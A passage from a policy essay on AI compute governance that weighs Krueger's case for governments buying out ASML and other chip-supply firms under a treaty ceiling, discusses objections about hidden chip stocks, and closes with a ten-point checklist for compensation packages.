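The Dutch would want to keep ASML's engineering teams intact so that the company could recover if the treaty failed. But intact teams would also make a quick restart possible, which someone who thinks that more AI chips could lead to human extinction would see as the main danger. Governments that plan a temporary ceiling should probably pay to preserve the teams. Those that want a permanent one would have to offer the Dutch more compensation, because ASML would be less able to recover.

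### Krueger's case for buyouts

Krueger argues that AI progress depends on enormous spending on hardware, so removing advanced chips and the factories that make them would stop it. Governments then wouldn't have to choose between watching everything people do with AI and letting terrorists use it to build weapons. The supply chain is concentrated enough for a few governments to shut it down.

Besides buying out the companies, governments would buy back chips whose location they didn't know, perhaps at well above their normal price. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little apart from AI, because phones and laptops have hardly improved in recent years. He wants governments to act soon, since the technology is spreading. He accepts that they might have to monitor former industry workers to make sure nobody restarted the industry in secret.

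The best reply is that a buyback wouldn't find every chip. A high price might persuade a private owner to hand over hidden chips, but it wouldn't persuade a government running a secret AI project. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips gives a country little advantage while others run much larger data centres under inspection. If the others had destroyed their chips, the same stock might give it a decisive lead, especially if researchers kept finding ways to do more with each chip. Krueger could answer that the hidden chips would wear out and nobody could replace them, which is a fair answer if a secret project needs ten years to succeed but a poor one if it needs three.

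This reply is much weaker against a plan to buy out the factories and leave existing chips in inspected data centres. But even that plan would be hard to finance, because there would be no new AI chips to tax and ASML's shareholders would ask for close to €590 billion. Dismantling fabs would also cost consumers more than Krueger suggests, because TSMC makes AI chips and phone chips on the same lines.

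A full buyout seems reasonable for a small company with one specialised product and no other buyers. For ASML, it makes sense only if governments have decided they never want the capacity back.

### A checklist for a proposed package

1. **Loss covered:** Does the package pay for profit below its level before the talks, or for lost growth and share value?
2. **Timing:** Will small suppliers receive money before their orders stop? If the EU has to approve the payments, it should do so before the ceiling takes effect.
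3. **Security:** How many years of payments are in escrow? With none, a company that sees a one-in-five risk of default each year may do better by fighting.
4. **Control:** Can one parliament stop the payments in an annual budget vote? A dedicated levy is safer.
5. **Incentives after signing:** Would the company gain by getting the ceiling lifted the following year? If it has already received everything, it would.
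6. **Other work:** Does the payment shrink when the company finds new customers? If so, it will probably look less hard for them.
7. **Cut-off dates:** Does the package exclude factories and orders that companies added after talks began?
8. **Allies:** Do the Netherlands and Japan receive money from countries that collect chip rents, and a vote on equipment sales?
9. **Teams:** Who pays the engineers, for how long, and to do what?
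10. **Restart:** How long would it take to resume production of EUV machines, and have the governments agreed on how long it should take?
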